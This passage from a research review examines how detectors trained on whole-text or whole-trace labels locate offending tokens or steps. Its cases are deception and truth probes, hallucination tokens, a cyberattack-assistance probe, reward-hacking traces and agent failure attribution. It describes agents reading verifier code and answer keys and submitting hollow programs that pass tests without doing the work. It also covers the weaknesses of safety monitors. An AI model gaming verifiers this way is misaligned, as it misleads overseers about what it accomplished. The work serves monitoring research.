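Rolling-window attention computes a separate attention-weighted average for each window of ten tokens and takes the highest as the score, so distant code cannot dilute the attack. But with any maximum, a longer prompt has more chances to raise a false alarm. If each position had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would raise a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59 percent of the time. Neighboring tokens are not independent, but the calculation helps to explain the 82 percent. That probe adds up the highest values from 20 *heads*, each a separate set of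 learned weights, so unusual tokens can raise the score through any of them.

When Kramár and colleagues scored texts by the highest moving average of the trained mean probe's token scores instead of their mean, misses fell from 99 to 2 percent, although false alarms rose. This suggests that the token scores contained information that the mean hid. A developer who wants a map should therefore not discard a detector's token scores just because its pooled score works badly on long texts.

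Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Mean pooling is still reasonable when evidence is spread throughout the text. McKenzie and colleagues tested probes for detecting high-stakes conversations, and those that pooled by attention, softmax or the mean did best. They suggest this is because almost every token helps establish the stakes.

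These results all evaluate detection, not maps. If a probe flagged a long attack because of a strange but harmless line in one of the repositories, Kramár and colleagues would still count the detection as a success.

### Reading the scores of individual units

The most direct map is the list of unit scores. With mean pooling and a linear probe, the list is the exact counterpart of a class activation map, because the text's score is the average of its token logits. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) draw such maps for deception, high stakes and flattery in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*.

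They also restrict which tokens the probe can learn from. In one of their deception datasets, the instructions tell the model to be honest or deceptive, and a probe trained on them could learn to detect the word "deceptive" instead of deception. They therefore train only on the reply, which in one example is 7 of 56 tokens. In the high-stakes data, they remove formatting tokens that are identical in every text and make up 53 percent of each training example.

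This kind of masking gives some information about location without step labels. For the label-leakage trace, a developer could leave out all tool output, so the map could not mark the printed score of 99 percent. But the model has read that score by steps 9 and 10, so its activations there also reflect it, and a probe could still learn to mark those steps.

For an attention probe, the natural map is weight times value, a_t v_t, because these products add up to S. Attention weights alone are misleading because they are never negative. In the clean text with values of 3 and −3, the weights would highlight the token with the value of −3, which is the evidence that the text is clean. The products are 0.15 and −2.85, so that token correctly gets a negative score. But the token with the value of 3 gets a score close to zero, so a reviewer looking for false alarms should check the values too.

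Repeated text is another problem for attention. Suppose one offending line receives half of all attention. If an identical line is added, each copy gets a third, so both look weaker than the original did. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that language models' attention splits like this when retrieved passages overlap. In its removal test, deleting the text with the least attention lowered the probability of the model's answer more than deleting the text with the most.

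### Deleting units and measuring the drop

*Occlusion* deletes one unit, runs the detector again and measures how far the score falls. For a text X and a detector F, the map value of unit i is

φ_i = F(X) − F(X without i)

This works with any detector, including one whose internal scores are unavailable, but each unit's value depends on the rest of the text. With mean pooling, deleting a unit lowers the score by (z_i − S)/(n − 1), so a unit gets a positive value only if it scores above the average. In the five-token example, the drops are 0.7, 0.2, 0.2, −0.55 and −0.55.

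Occlusion fails when the evidence is redundant. Suppose an agent copies the test answers in two lines, each with a logit of 5, and every other line has a logit of −1. With maximum pooling, the score is 5. Deleting either of the two lines leaves the other, so the score is still 5 and both lines get a map value of zero. Deleting both lowers the score by 6. The map therefore misses both lines, even though the detector classifies the trace correctly.

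This also happens with real documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested 157 facts from long documents with text and charts. For 41 to 56 percent of them, hiding one region that contained the fact did not change a model's answer, but hiding every copy did.

*Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Evers and Ramchurn, 2022) describes the opposite method, which gives the detector one unit at a time. Each of the two copying lines then scores 5 and every other line scores −1, so the map is correct. But scoring each unit on its own fails when the harm comes from a combination, as with the hot tub booked for a pregnant client. Occlusion handles that case well, because deleting either fact removes the conflict.

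Averaging the two methods gives the copying lines a value of 2.5 each. A more thorough approach deletes many random groups of units and fits a linear model that predicts the score from the units that remain. If the groups cover all four combinations of keeping or deleting the two copying lines equally, the model gives each line a value of 3, and together they account for the full drop of 6. Early and colleagues use the single-unit scores to choose the groups, since random groups can easily miss the important combinations. For a trace of 264 commands, deleting each command once takes 264 extra runs, and deleting every pair takes 34,716.

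In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation by using occlusion only during training. They work with language models turned into classifiers, which choose an answer without writing any text first. They delete each sentence or table row in turn, record how much the probability of the chosen answer falls, and train a small linear model to predict those drops from the classifier's attention. After training, one run of the classifier is enough to produce a map.

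The linear model matched human-marked evidence better than occlusion did, even though it learned only from occlusion. Its top choice was correct more often than occlusion's on 20 of 24 classifiers. The two methods were about equal when a single passage could change the answer, but the linear model did better when the evidence appeared more than once. A likely reason is that repeated evidence occurs in only some of the training texts, so the linear model learns what evidence usually looks like. Similarly, the segmentation network scored slightly higher than its own pseudo-labels.

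Deletion is harder to interpret in agent traces. If we delete the command in step 5 but keep its output, the remaining trace makes no sense, and the score may change for that reason alone. For a probe, there are also two ways to delete a step. We can leave its tokens out of the pooling, which takes little compute, but the activations of later tokens still reflect the step. Or we can delete the text and run the language model again, which removes that influence too, so the drop in score includes the step's effect on the activations of later tokens.

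## How well coarse labels find the offending words

A developer can train a detector on coarse labels alone, but checking whether it flags the right words requires word-level labels, at least for the test texts. Rathi and Radford had such labels when they tested whether a classifier could learn to find medical words from document labels. Researchers studying false statements often score only the detector's verdict on a whole answer, which doesn't show whether it found the false words.

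### Medical words from document labels

To label individual tokens, Rathi and Radford used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognizable topic. One language model described each feature, and another, Claude Sonnet 4, picked out the medical ones. Dropping features with unreliable descriptions left 600. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were four or more standard deviations above their average. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens with at least one active medical feature, so it could cover all of "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter". This resembles choosing seeds in an image and spreading them, except that the seeds here don't come from a classifier trained on coarse labels.

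For the coarse labels, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whole documents or single sentences, and every token took the label of its document or sentence. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes on each kind of label, using the same documents and the same small language model. With token labels, this kind of probe reached an F1 of about 0.88 on web documents. Probes trained on document or sentence labels were only slightly worse at reproducing the token labels.

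The probes must have learned more than to repeat the document's label. When half of the tokens are medical, marking every token gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, far below the probes' 0.88. A probe could easily have learned to mark every word in a medical document, because this language model combines information from both sides of each token. Even the model's activations for the word "the" may reflect that the text is about medicine.

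The task was probably easier because Claude Sonnet 4 both labeled the documents and decided which features were medical, so the training and test labels shared a definition of medicine. A developer who trains on failed runs and then compares the map with a reviewer's marks doesn't have this advantage.

Rathi and Radford also used the probes to filter text and trained language models of up to 521 million parameters on what remained. The filters trained on coarse labels worked, but marginally worse than the one trained on token labels, and they scaled less well to larger models. Another experiment suggests that such small differences in accuracy matter. Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some decisions of their best classifier, which disagreed with the token labels 11 percent of the time, and found that even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

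A developer might recover some of the lost accuracy by training a second model on the first one's output, as segmentation researchers do with pseudo-labels. Rathi and Radford trained a probe on a model with 13 million parameters, labeled new text with it, and used those labels to train a second probe on a model with 224 million parameters. The second probe was more accurate than the first at labeling tokens. When they did the same with document classifiers, the second was consistently worse than the first. But the first probe was trained on token labels, so the experiment doesn't show that training a second model would remove the errors that coarse labels cause.

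### Whether density explains the success

Prediction 5 was that coarse labels suffice for dense targets and fail for sparse ones. Rathi and Radford's document classifier labeled 18 percent of web documents medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical, compared with nine in ten in the prediction's example of a medical article. Copying the document's label to every token therefore mislabels about half of the tokens in a medical document.

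The formula for copied labels shows why this need not matter. Suppose medical tokens make up 50 percent of medical documents and 5 percent of other documents, and the training data have equal numbers of tokens from both. The best possible scores are then

medical tokens: 50/(50 + 5) = 0.91

other tokens: 50/(50 + 95) = 0.34

A threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly. The wrongly labeled words do no harm because they are even more common in documents with the opposite label.

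In principle, the same formula also works for a very sparse target. If one command in 264 is a hack and clean traces contain none, the hack scores 1 and the other commands score 263/(263 + 264) = 0.499. Density matters when some harmless context also predicts the label. If such context makes up 5 percent of the positive examples and 1 percent of the negative ones, it scores 0.83 and the map marks it.

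| Positive example | Target | Marked context | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical document | 50% of tokens | 5% of tokens | 50/55 = 0.91 |
| Hacked trace | 1 command | 13 commands | 1/14 = 0.07 |

The same amount of context barely affects the map of the medical document and ruins the map of the trace.

Finding a sparse target also lowers a detector's training loss very little. If the detector scores every command in a hacked trace at 0.5, its average loss on that trace is 0.693. Scoring the one hacked command perfectly lowers the loss only to 0.690, so using a common but weak hint, such as the topic of the task, can easily lower it more.

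Density is therefore a likely reason for the success, but Rathi and Radford did not vary it. Their result supports prediction 5 where the target is dense, and their data could be used to test the sparse case. Their token classifier found no medical tokens in about 23 percent of the web documents, while 37 percent were more than a tenth medical. The other 40 percent had a few medical tokens each. If prediction 5 is right, the gap between coarse and fine training should be widest in those documents.

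The same figures show that the document labels broke the multiple instance learning rule that a negative bag contains no positive items. About 77 percent of the documents contained medical tokens but only 18 percent were labeled medical, so at least 59 percent were labeled non-medical despite containing medical tokens. The label meant "mainly about medicine" rather than "contains medical words". This did little harm, probably because medical words were still much more common in the medical documents.

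The choice of training documents may also have reduced how much context was marked. Three quarters of them were academic texts, drawn equally from seven collections that included biology and chemistry papers as well as medical ones. Biology papers share much of their vocabulary with medical papers, including terms for experiments and statistics, so they serve as counterexamples, like pictures of rails without a train. This matters for prediction 2, because a developer without such close counterexamples should expect the map to mark more harmless context.

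### False answers scored as a whole

False statements are usually sparser than medical words, and Niu and colleagues designed their detector, HaMI, for sparse evidence. It learns from the k highest-scoring tokens in each answer (top-k pooling), where k is a tenth of the answer's length, rounded down, plus one. Training raises the average score of those tokens in false answers and lowers it in correct ones.

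The selected tokens do not by themselves locate the false words, because HaMI also selects about a tenth of the tokens in a correct answer. The number selected depends on the length of the answer, not on how much of it is false. In a 20-token answer with a four-token false name, HaMI selects three tokens, so recall can be at most 0.75. In a 740-token answer with the same name, it selects 75 tokens, so precision can be at most 4/75, or about 0.05. A developer can avoid this limit by applying a threshold to the token scores, but training has still raised the scores of the other 71 selected tokens.

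HaMI's training also penalizes the squared difference between the scores of neighboring tokens. Suppose one token scores 1 and all the others score 0. The two jumps give a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the tokens on either side score 0.5 instead, there are four smaller jumps, and the penalty falls to 4 × 0.25 = 1. The penalty is therefore lower when a high score tapers off over neighboring tokens. A conditional random field reduces this kind of penalty where the color changes, but HaMI applies the same penalty everywhere, so it can spread a high score from a false name to the true words next to it.

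Niu and colleagues measured detection with the *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. AUROC depends only on the score of the whole answer, so a detector that recognized every false answer from the period at the end would get a perfect AUROC, even though its map wouldn't show which words were false.

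*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) compares HaMI with other detectors on three language models, using both short and long answers. The short answers came from four question sets and averaged between 6 and 35 tokens. The long answers, tested with two models, had a median length of about 740 tokens. The table shows AUROC, averaged over the four question sets for short answers.

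| Detector | Short, Llama 8B | Short, Mistral 12B | Short, Llama 70B | Long, Llama 8B | Long, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.889 | 0.623 | 0.633 |
| HaMI | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.711 | 0.665 |
| HaMI with consistency | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.885 | 0.711 | 0.663 |
| Mean of each feature | 0.847 | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.759 | 0.739 |
| Maximum of each feature | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.900 | 0.783 | 0.739 |

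The probe in the first row reads only one token, always in the same position, so it has no map. On short answers it still did about as well as HaMI with the smallest model and better with the largest. The last token's activations can reflect everything before it, so a probe can learn that something is wrong without learning where. The probe worked much less well on long answers.

The version of HaMI with consistency has the model answer the same question several times and measures the share of answers that agree in meaning with the one being tested. It then multiplies the activations of every token in that answer by the same factor, which is based on this share. This raised AUROC by 5 points on short answers from the smallest model. Because the factor is the same for every token, it can help detect a false answer but not find which words in it are false. Both results fit prediction 4, that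 good detection does not ensure good localization. They don't test it directly, because Fujikawa and Sato did not score the maps and left localization to future work.

### Why the best detector is harder to read

Fujikawa and Sato's own detector, in the last row of the table, computes 256 features for each token instead of a single score. It takes the highest value of each feature anywhere in the answer, and the answer's score is a weighted sum of those values. The score can therefore combine evidence from different words, which could help when a claim is false only in light of something said earlier.

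A developer could still get a map from it by assigning each feature's contribution to the token where that feature has its highest value. For example, suppose there are three tokens and two features with weights 2 and 1.

| Token | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| B | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

The credits add up to the answer's score of 8, but B gets none even though it is almost as strong as A. If A and B are parts of the same false name, the map misses half of it. This kind of reading should therefore under-localize.

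Fujikawa and Sato also prove that max pooling gives larger gradients than mean pooling when evidence is sparse. If each feature is active on a fraction α of the tokens and the activations of all tokens are equally large, the squared gradient of the answer's score is at least 1/α² times larger with max pooling. For features active on a tenth of the tokens, it is at least 100 times larger. The gain in detection was much smaller, between 1.5 and 2.1 points of AUROC on short answers. The proof compares the two rules at the same weights, but a detector with mean pooling can partly make up for its weaker gradients during training.

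These results are only indirect evidence for prediction 3, that pooling governs the size of the map. The proof shows that max pooling concentrates training on fewer tokens, which should produce smaller maps, but AUROC doesn't measure map size.

The labels for the long answers raise another problem. They come from LongFact++, a dataset that records whether a web search supported each name, date or other checkable item in an answer. Fujikawa and Sato called an answer false if at least 10 percent of its checked items lacked support. An answer with four unsupported items out of 50 is therefore again a negative bag with positive items, and HaMI's training lowers the scores of whichever tokens look most false in it, even though some of them may really be false.

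HaMI may have done 5 to 7 points worse than the mean on long answers partly because the label depends on the share of false items, which an average can reflect better than the few highest scores. LongFact++ also has labels for individual items, which could be used to test the map by checking whether a detector trained on whole answers had found the unsupported items.

### Marks on words before the claim is complete

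Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad looked more closely at which words truth probes mark. Common probes learn only from the last token of each statement, so their training doesn't cover the words before it. The researchers compared several such probes with their own method, sAwMIL, on 16 language models and three sets of simple statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

One common probe uses the direction in activation space from the average false statement to the average true one. The researchers let it abstain when a score fell outside the usual range for true and false statements. They then showed its scores for every word in seven example texts, using one layer of Llama 3 8B. In five, it confidently classified words that came before the claim was complete. It also gave confident scores to some words in a sentence that made no factual claim.

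In one example, more text followed a false statement. The probe correctly classified the period after the statement as false, with a score of 0.39 on a scale where 0 is false and 1 is true. It then scored the question mark at the end of the text 0.95. A developer who reads only the last token's score would conclude that the statement was true.

These errors resemble the spill of "boat" onto water but have a different cause. The probe marks the words "the city of" because it never saw such words in training. Copying each statement's label to all its words would have pushed their scores toward 0.5, because they are about equally common under both labels, unlike water, which is more common in pictures of boats. The errors are therefore weak evidence for prediction 2.

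sAwMIL trains on all the words in three stages. It first fits a linear classifier to statements as bags of tokens. It then takes the highest-scoring tokens in the positive statements as positive examples and treats all the others as negative. Finally, it trains an ordinary classifier on these new token labels. The last two stages correspond to choosing seeds and training on pseudo-labels in segmentation. The method trains separate classifiers for "true", "false" and "neither", with statements about invented places as examples of "neither".

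In the same example texts, sAwMIL marked the words that completed a claim and left the earlier ones unmarked. In its second stage, though, a token can become a positive example only if it is in the part that determines whether the statement is true. The researchers know where this part begins because all the statements follow fixed patterns. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", this rules out every word except "Latvia" before the scores are considered. The result therefore shows what coarse labels can achieve with a strong hint about location, which ordinary answers don't provide.

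Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also compared the probes on classifying whole statements. The common probes did much worse when they used scores from all the tokens instead of only the last one, while sAwMIL did about equally well either way. It also beat a similar classifier trained only on last tokens in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. This adds a qualification to prediction 4. A detector with a bad map can still classify well if it reads one well-chosen token, but if it takes the highest score in the text, a high score on the wrong word can change the classification.

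### The first false token

Some words in a false passage may be easier to detect than others, just as a dog's head is easier to detect in an image than the rest of its body. Snel and Oh (2025) studied RAGTruth, a collection of language-model answers with false or unsupported passages marked, in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*. They used four open models to recompute the token probabilities in each answer, then tested whether simple measures of uncertainty could separate the false tokens from the rest. *Entropy*, which is high when a model spreads probability across many possible next tokens, separated them most clearly.

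AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a false passage but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens in the same passage. A likely reason is that the model is uncertain which name to invent, but the start of the name largely determines the rest. If it wrongly credits a discovery to Marie Curie, its uncertainty may be high before "Marie" but very low before "Curie".

The median false passage was six to eight tokens long. A map that marked only the first token of a seven-token passage would have a precision of 1 but a recall and IoU of 1/7, or about 0.14. Such a map would be good enough to direct a reviewer to the passage or trigger an alarm, but not to filter out the whole passage.

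The pattern of errors resembles an image classifier's, but the cause is different. The first false token stands out even before anyone trains a detector, because the model writes tokens in order. A probe on activations might find the later tokens more easily, since their activations also reflect the start of the passage. Snel and Oh suggest instead that activations could widen the difference between first and later tokens.

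Even at an AUROC of 0.8, most of the tokens a map marks can be false alarms. Suppose the scores of first false tokens and of all other tokens follow two bell curves of equal width, and the threshold wrongly marks 10 percent of the other tokens. The map marks about 46 percent of the first false tokens. If one token in 100 is a first false token, only about 4 percent of the marks are correct. Snel and Oh also found that detectability varied a lot from one answer to the next.

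Some of the signal may come from a token's position in a name rather than from the name being false. True names also begin with a hard-to-predict token and continue with easier ones. Snel and Oh checked truthful text for a similar pattern, but they grouped tokens by position in the answer, not by position within a name or date. Comparing the first tokens of false and true names would show how much of the signal comes from falsehood.

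Their finding provides a measure of which parts of the misbehavior are weakly indicative, independent of the detector's own map. It doesn't test prediction 1, that a map will miss those parts, because they did not train a detector on coarse labels. RAGTruth has suitable data for such a test. For the smallest Llama model, it contains 1,012 answers with at least one false passage and 1,133 without any. A researcher could train a detector on those answer labels alone, then compare its recall on the first tokens of false passages with its recall on the later ones. Equal recall would count against prediction 1. If they used HaMI, they would also need to run it without the smoothing penalty, because the penalty could raise the scores of later tokens just for being next to the first.

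## How well coarse labels find the offending step in an agent trace

Rathi and Radford found that document labels were almost as good as token labels for finding medical words. Alfano and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on agent traces and got a very different result. Their Iris Cyber Probe is a detector for agents that help with cyberattacks. It reads the activations of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter language model, and updates a small memory at every token, so each score can depend on everything earlier in the trace.

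### One label per trace or one per chunk

To get fine labels, Alfano and colleagues had a language model read each whole trace and divide it into chunks. The model chose boundaries from a list of candidates, such as the ends of sentences or code blocks, and began a new chunk when the intent changed. A judge model then labeled each chunk using only the text up to that point.

In the data from deployed systems, the judge failed to label only 80 of 16,989 requests and 6 of 48,659 chunks of *assistance*, meaning the agent's own reasoning, replies and commands. The 52,387 training traces contained 1,041,072 labeled chunks, about 20 per trace, and 22 percent of the chunks were harmful.

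The coarse labels came from the fine ones. A trace counted as harmful if the judge considered any of its chunks harmful. Multiple instance learning assumes this rule, but labels based on outcomes often break it. The researchers then trained a pair of probes at each of three learning rates, with the same architecture, starting weights and number of passes through the data. Both probes used the weighted loss from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but one applied it within each chunk and the other across the whole trace.

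| Learning rate | Training labels | Request chunks | Assistance chunks | Whole traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | Chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| 0.0003 | Trace | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |
| 0.001 | Chunk | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.943 |
| 0.001 | Trace | 0.654 | 0.624 | 0.960 |
| 0.003 | Chunk | 0.889 | 0.843 | 0.939 |
| 0.003 | Trace | 0.596 | 0.624 | 0.950 |

The measure is a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates up to 10 percent, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. A value of p corresponds to an average recall of 0.05 + 0.95(2p − 1) over that range. At the lowest learning rate, average recall on harmful requests was therefore 81 percent for the probe with chunk labels and 32 percent for the probe with trace labels. For assistance, the figures were 74 and 27 percent. For whole traces, the probe with trace labels did slightly better, at 92 percent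 compared with 90 percent.

This is the clearest support so far for prediction 4, that good detection does not ensure good localization. The probe with trace labels had about a twentieth as many labels, but that can't be the main reason it localized poorly, since it learned enough from them to do best on whole traces. The coarse labels were also as accurate as the fine ones, because both came from the same judge. The probe localized poorly mainly because its labels contained no information about location.

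The weighted loss could cause this. Suppose a harmful trace has 18,600 tokens, the median length in the training data. One token in a harmful chunk has a logit of 5, the 100 tokens in a second harmful chunk have logits of 0, and all the others have logits of −3. At the temperature of 0.5 used here, the top token gets over 99 percent of the weight, and the 100 tokens in the second chunk share less than half a percent. Training on the trace label would barely raise their scores. With chunk labels, the second chunk has its own loss and gets a full correction.

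The probe's memory could cause the opposite error. After a harmful request, the probe's score can stay high for the rest of the trace, even when the agent refuses, because training on trace labels does little to penalize this. The table's scores combine missed harmful chunks with harmless chunks marked as harmful, so they don't show which error was more common.

Density explains less here than prediction 5 would suggest. The published error rates imply that about a third of the chunks in the harmful test traces were harmful, compared with about half of the tokens in Rathi and Radford's medical documents, a modest difference for such a large change in the result. A more likely reason is that most of the non-medical words in medical documents also appear in ordinary documents, while the harmless chunks of an attack concern the same machines and tools as the harmful ones and may rarely occur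 in clean traces.

Fine labels did not remove this problem. The final version of the probe, also trained on chunk labels, flagged 93.1 percent of the harmful chunks when set to flag at most 5 percent of clean validation traces. It also flagged 21.0 percent of the harmless chunks in harmful traces, but only 0.80 percent of those in clean traces. About 96 percent of its false marks were therefore in traces that contained harm. Some of those marks may be correct, since many of the flagged chunks looked harmful when Alfano and colleagues inspected them. The rest fit prediction 2, that a map marks context.

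Prediction 4 holds up less well when the labels stay the same and only the architecture changes. Six probes trained on chunk labels scored between 0.930 and 0.951 on whole traces and between 0.786 and 0.884 on chunks. The two that did worst on traces also did worst on chunks. A developer can therefore use whole-trace scores to help reject a weak architecture, but those scores understate how much worse it will do on chunks.

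### Early signs of reward hacking

Step labels are harder to find for reward hacking. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal et al., 2026) collects hacks of tasks that an agent performs by typing commands, where a program called a *verifier* tests the result. An added prompt told the agent to find shortcuts past the verifier instead of doing the task properly. More than 40,000 trials on 1,860 tasks, followed by further trials on the most promising tasks, yielded 331 hackable tasks and 3,632 traces with successful hacks. The dataset also includes 2,352 honest traces.

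Belenky and colleagues trained a small detector on this data with labels for whole traces only. They recorded three facts about each trace: whether the agent earned the reward, whether it did so through an exploit, and whether it had the hacking prompt. A network with 14 million parameters turns each trace into a list of 128 numbers. Training makes the distance between two lists match the number of facts on which the traces differ:

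target distance = 2 × (number of differing facts)/3

The honest agent had no hacking prompt, so a rewarded hack differs from an honest success in two facts, and their target distance is 4/3. A linear probe then predicts from the 128 numbers whether the trace contains a hack.

The probe detected hacks very well for its size. It reached an AUROC of 0.9467 and caught 83 percent of the hacks at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. On a subset of the test traces, it caught 91 percent at that rate, while GPT-5.4, prompted as a judge, caught 71 percent.

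Belenky and colleagues mapped 200 test traces by occluding one action at a time and measuring how much the score changed. In the hack traces, about 54 percent of the total change came from the first 20 percent of the trace. Typically, the agent inspected the verifier or the test files and carried out the exploit later. Without step labels, we can't tell whether this early peak is in the right place.

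Bercovich and colleagues assigned each hack to one or more categories, and 529 of the 3,632 hacks involved reading the verifier's source code or an answer key. In those traces, opening the file is probably part of the misconduct, as in step 4 of the label-leakage example.

But 2,243 hacks, or 62 percent, were "hollow implementations", programs that pass the tests without doing the work. In these hacks, the misconduct is writing and submitting the program. Inspecting the tests, which honest programmers also do, is at most preparation. In *BenchShield*, the median first attempt at a hack came 60 percent of the way through the run. If hollow implementations have similar timing, a peak in the first fifth comes well before the misconduct.

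The hacking prompt could make the signs appear earlier, because an agent told to find a weakness has a reason to look at the verifier immediately. Without that instruction, an agent may try the task honestly first, as in steps 1 to 3 of the example, and look for a shortcut only after a disappointing score.

The way the researchers made the map could also produce an early peak. The 54 percent figure adds up absolute changes, so it includes actions whose removal made the trace look more like a hack. Using absolute changes can't explain the whole pattern, because the signed values were also positive through roughly the first third of the hack traces. Another possible cause is the network's input limit of 4,096 tokens. A typical trace has around 10,000, and if the network drops the end of a long trace, nothing there can affect the score.

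Occlusion also tends to miss repeated evidence, so three edits to the same test file may score lower than a single inspection of the verifier.

One experiment gives some independent evidence that the marked actions matter. Belenky and colleagues deleted from each trace the two actions that most affected their own detector, then showed the rest to GPT-5.4. Its AUROC fell from 0.951 to 0.930, compared with 0.949 after deleting two random actions. With five deletions, both methods gave 0.928. They conclude that both detectors use the same signal, which seems too strong for such small and inconsistent differences. Even if GPT-5.4 does rely on these actions, it may treat inspecting the verifier as suspicious whether or not the inspection is part of the hack.

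The map also depends heavily on what the agent writes about its plans. Removing the agent's written reasoning at test time lowered the AUROC to 0.6213. This score understates the information in the commands, because the network was trained only on traces that included reasoning. A network trained on traces without reasoning reached 0.7631. In Bercovich and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 still reached 0.92 without the reasoning, so the commands contain much more evidence than the small network used.

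In the hack traces, a language model had rewritten the agents' messages, including their reasoning, to remove explicit references to hacking and so hide the hacking prompt. The other traces kept their original wording. The detector may therefore have learned the style of the rewriting as well as signs of hacking, which would inflate both its accuracy and its apparent dependence on reasoning.

The negative labels are also a problem. In 1,212 of the 7,114 traces that Belenky and colleagues used, the agent had the hacking prompt but earned no reward. They say these agents refused to hack, while Bercovich and colleagues call the traces "no-reward attempts". Any failed hack among these traces would be labeled clean, so training would lower the scores of the steps where the agent tried to cheat.

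The early peak seems to reflect a mixture of real misconduct, preparation and side effects of the method. There is good evidence that this detector responds to the beginning of the trace, but weak evidence that the hack occurs there.

### Failed tasks and misleading consequences

An agent can fail without misbehaving, for example by clicking on the wrong link. Such failures are still a useful test, because researchers have labeled the decisive error in many of them. The best-known collection is Who&When, from Zhang and colleagues. It has 126 runs by automatically assembled agent teams, with at most ten steps each, and 58 runs by a hand-built team, which average 52 steps and have as many as 130.

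Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues try to find the decisive error using runs known only to have failed. Their method, SOAP, runs a language model on each step together with the steps before it, then averages the model's activations over the step's tokens to get one vector per step. It then applies singular value decomposition to the vectors from many failed runs to find the directions that best summarize them. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so these directions mainly describe ordinary behavior.

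The base score of a step is high when its vector has little in common with a selected set C of those directions:

q(v) = (1/|C|) Σ ⟨v, d⟩², with S = 1/q(v)

The sum runs over the directions d in C, and ⟨v, d⟩ measures how far v extends along d. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to q to prevent division by zero.) If an ordinary step extends 3 and 4 units along two directions, q is (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5 and the score is 0.08. A step that extends only 1 and 2 units has a q of 2.5 and a score of 0.4.

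SOAP's training runs all have the same label, so it has no clean bags to compare with and is closer to a detector of unusual steps than to multiple instance learning. The label only determines which runs supply the directions. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested how much the label matters by taking the directions from a separate collection of tool-use runs. On the short Who&When runs, the full method found the decisive error 42.9 percent of the time with directions from failed runs, 38.1 percent with directions from successful runs, and 33.3 percent with random directions. Knowing that the runs had failed therefore added about five percentage points, or three of the 63 test runs.

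A high base score often belongs to a consequence of the error, the downstream contamination described earlier. SOAP corrects for this with the language model's attention. For each later step t, it measures how much attention the tokens of t give to each earlier step i, and rescales the amounts to weights w that sum to 1. Each earlier step then gets credit for the scores of the later steps that depend on it:

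B(i) = Σ w(i,t)S(t) / Σ w(i,t)

new score = S(i) + γB(i)

Both sums run over the steps after i, and γ controls the strength of the correction. The division keeps an early step from getting a high score just because many steps follow it.

In one example, a team of agents had to find out which command someone clicked in a video. The scores below are in thousandths.

| Step | What happened | Base score | New score |
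|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An agent restated the task | 12.32 | 19.94 |
| 1 | An agent submitted code that could not handle an empty search result | 17.44 | 30.42 |
| 2 | The terminal printed an error message | 21.64 | 21.64 |
| 3 | The agent asked the others to open the link | 15.76 | 28.63 |
| 4 | It repeated its instructions | 21.45 | 21.45 |
| 5 | The run ended without an answer | 4.87 | 4.87 |

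The error message had the highest base score, although the faulty code in step 1 was the decisive error. For these runs, γ was 0.6 and each step's score was passed only to the earlier step that received most of its attention. Step 2's score was passed to step 1, which rose to 17.44 + 0.6 × 21.64 = 30.42. Step 3 rose almost as much, because step 4 repeated it and also had a high base score, so the corrected scores ranked step 1 first by only a small margin.

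The next table shows how often the decisive error received the highest score, averaged over three random splits of each dataset. TraceElephant is the benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*.

| Dataset | Test runs | Base score | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | 63 | 39.15% | 47.62% |
| Who&When, long runs | 29 | 33.33% | 34.48% |
| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | 43 | 33.33% | 35.66% |
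| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 46 | 21.01% | 23.19% |
| CORRECT-ERROR | over 1,000 | 61.38% | 61.78% |

The gain on the short Who&When runs is about five runs out of 63. On CORRECT-ERROR, by far the largest dataset, the gain is 0.4 points, less than the variation between the three divisions. A second language model gave a similar gain on the short Who&When runs, from 38.62 to 45.50 percent, and none on the long ones. When the first model was given the correct answer to the task, its gain on the short runs shrank from 8.5 points to 2.1.

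Downstream contamination is easy to see in individual runs, but these results don't show that it causes most localization errors. If the base score usually peaked too late, a simple penalty on later steps should help. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tuned such a penalty, which raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the short Who&When runs and 0.2 on CORRECT-ERROR. Always choosing the earliest of the five highest-scoring steps lowered accuracy on CORRECT-ERROR from 61 to 5 percent. Attention helps choose among the earlier steps, at least on the short Who&When runs, but many of the remaining errors must have another cause.

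SOAP also uses some fine labels, since its settings were chosen using step labels from a fifth of the runs.

### Comparison with prompted models

The simplest alternative is to show a language model the failed run and ask which step caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2025 with GPT-4o, giving it each run all at once but not the correct answer to the task. It named the right step in 13.5 percent of the short runs and 3.5 percent of the long ones.

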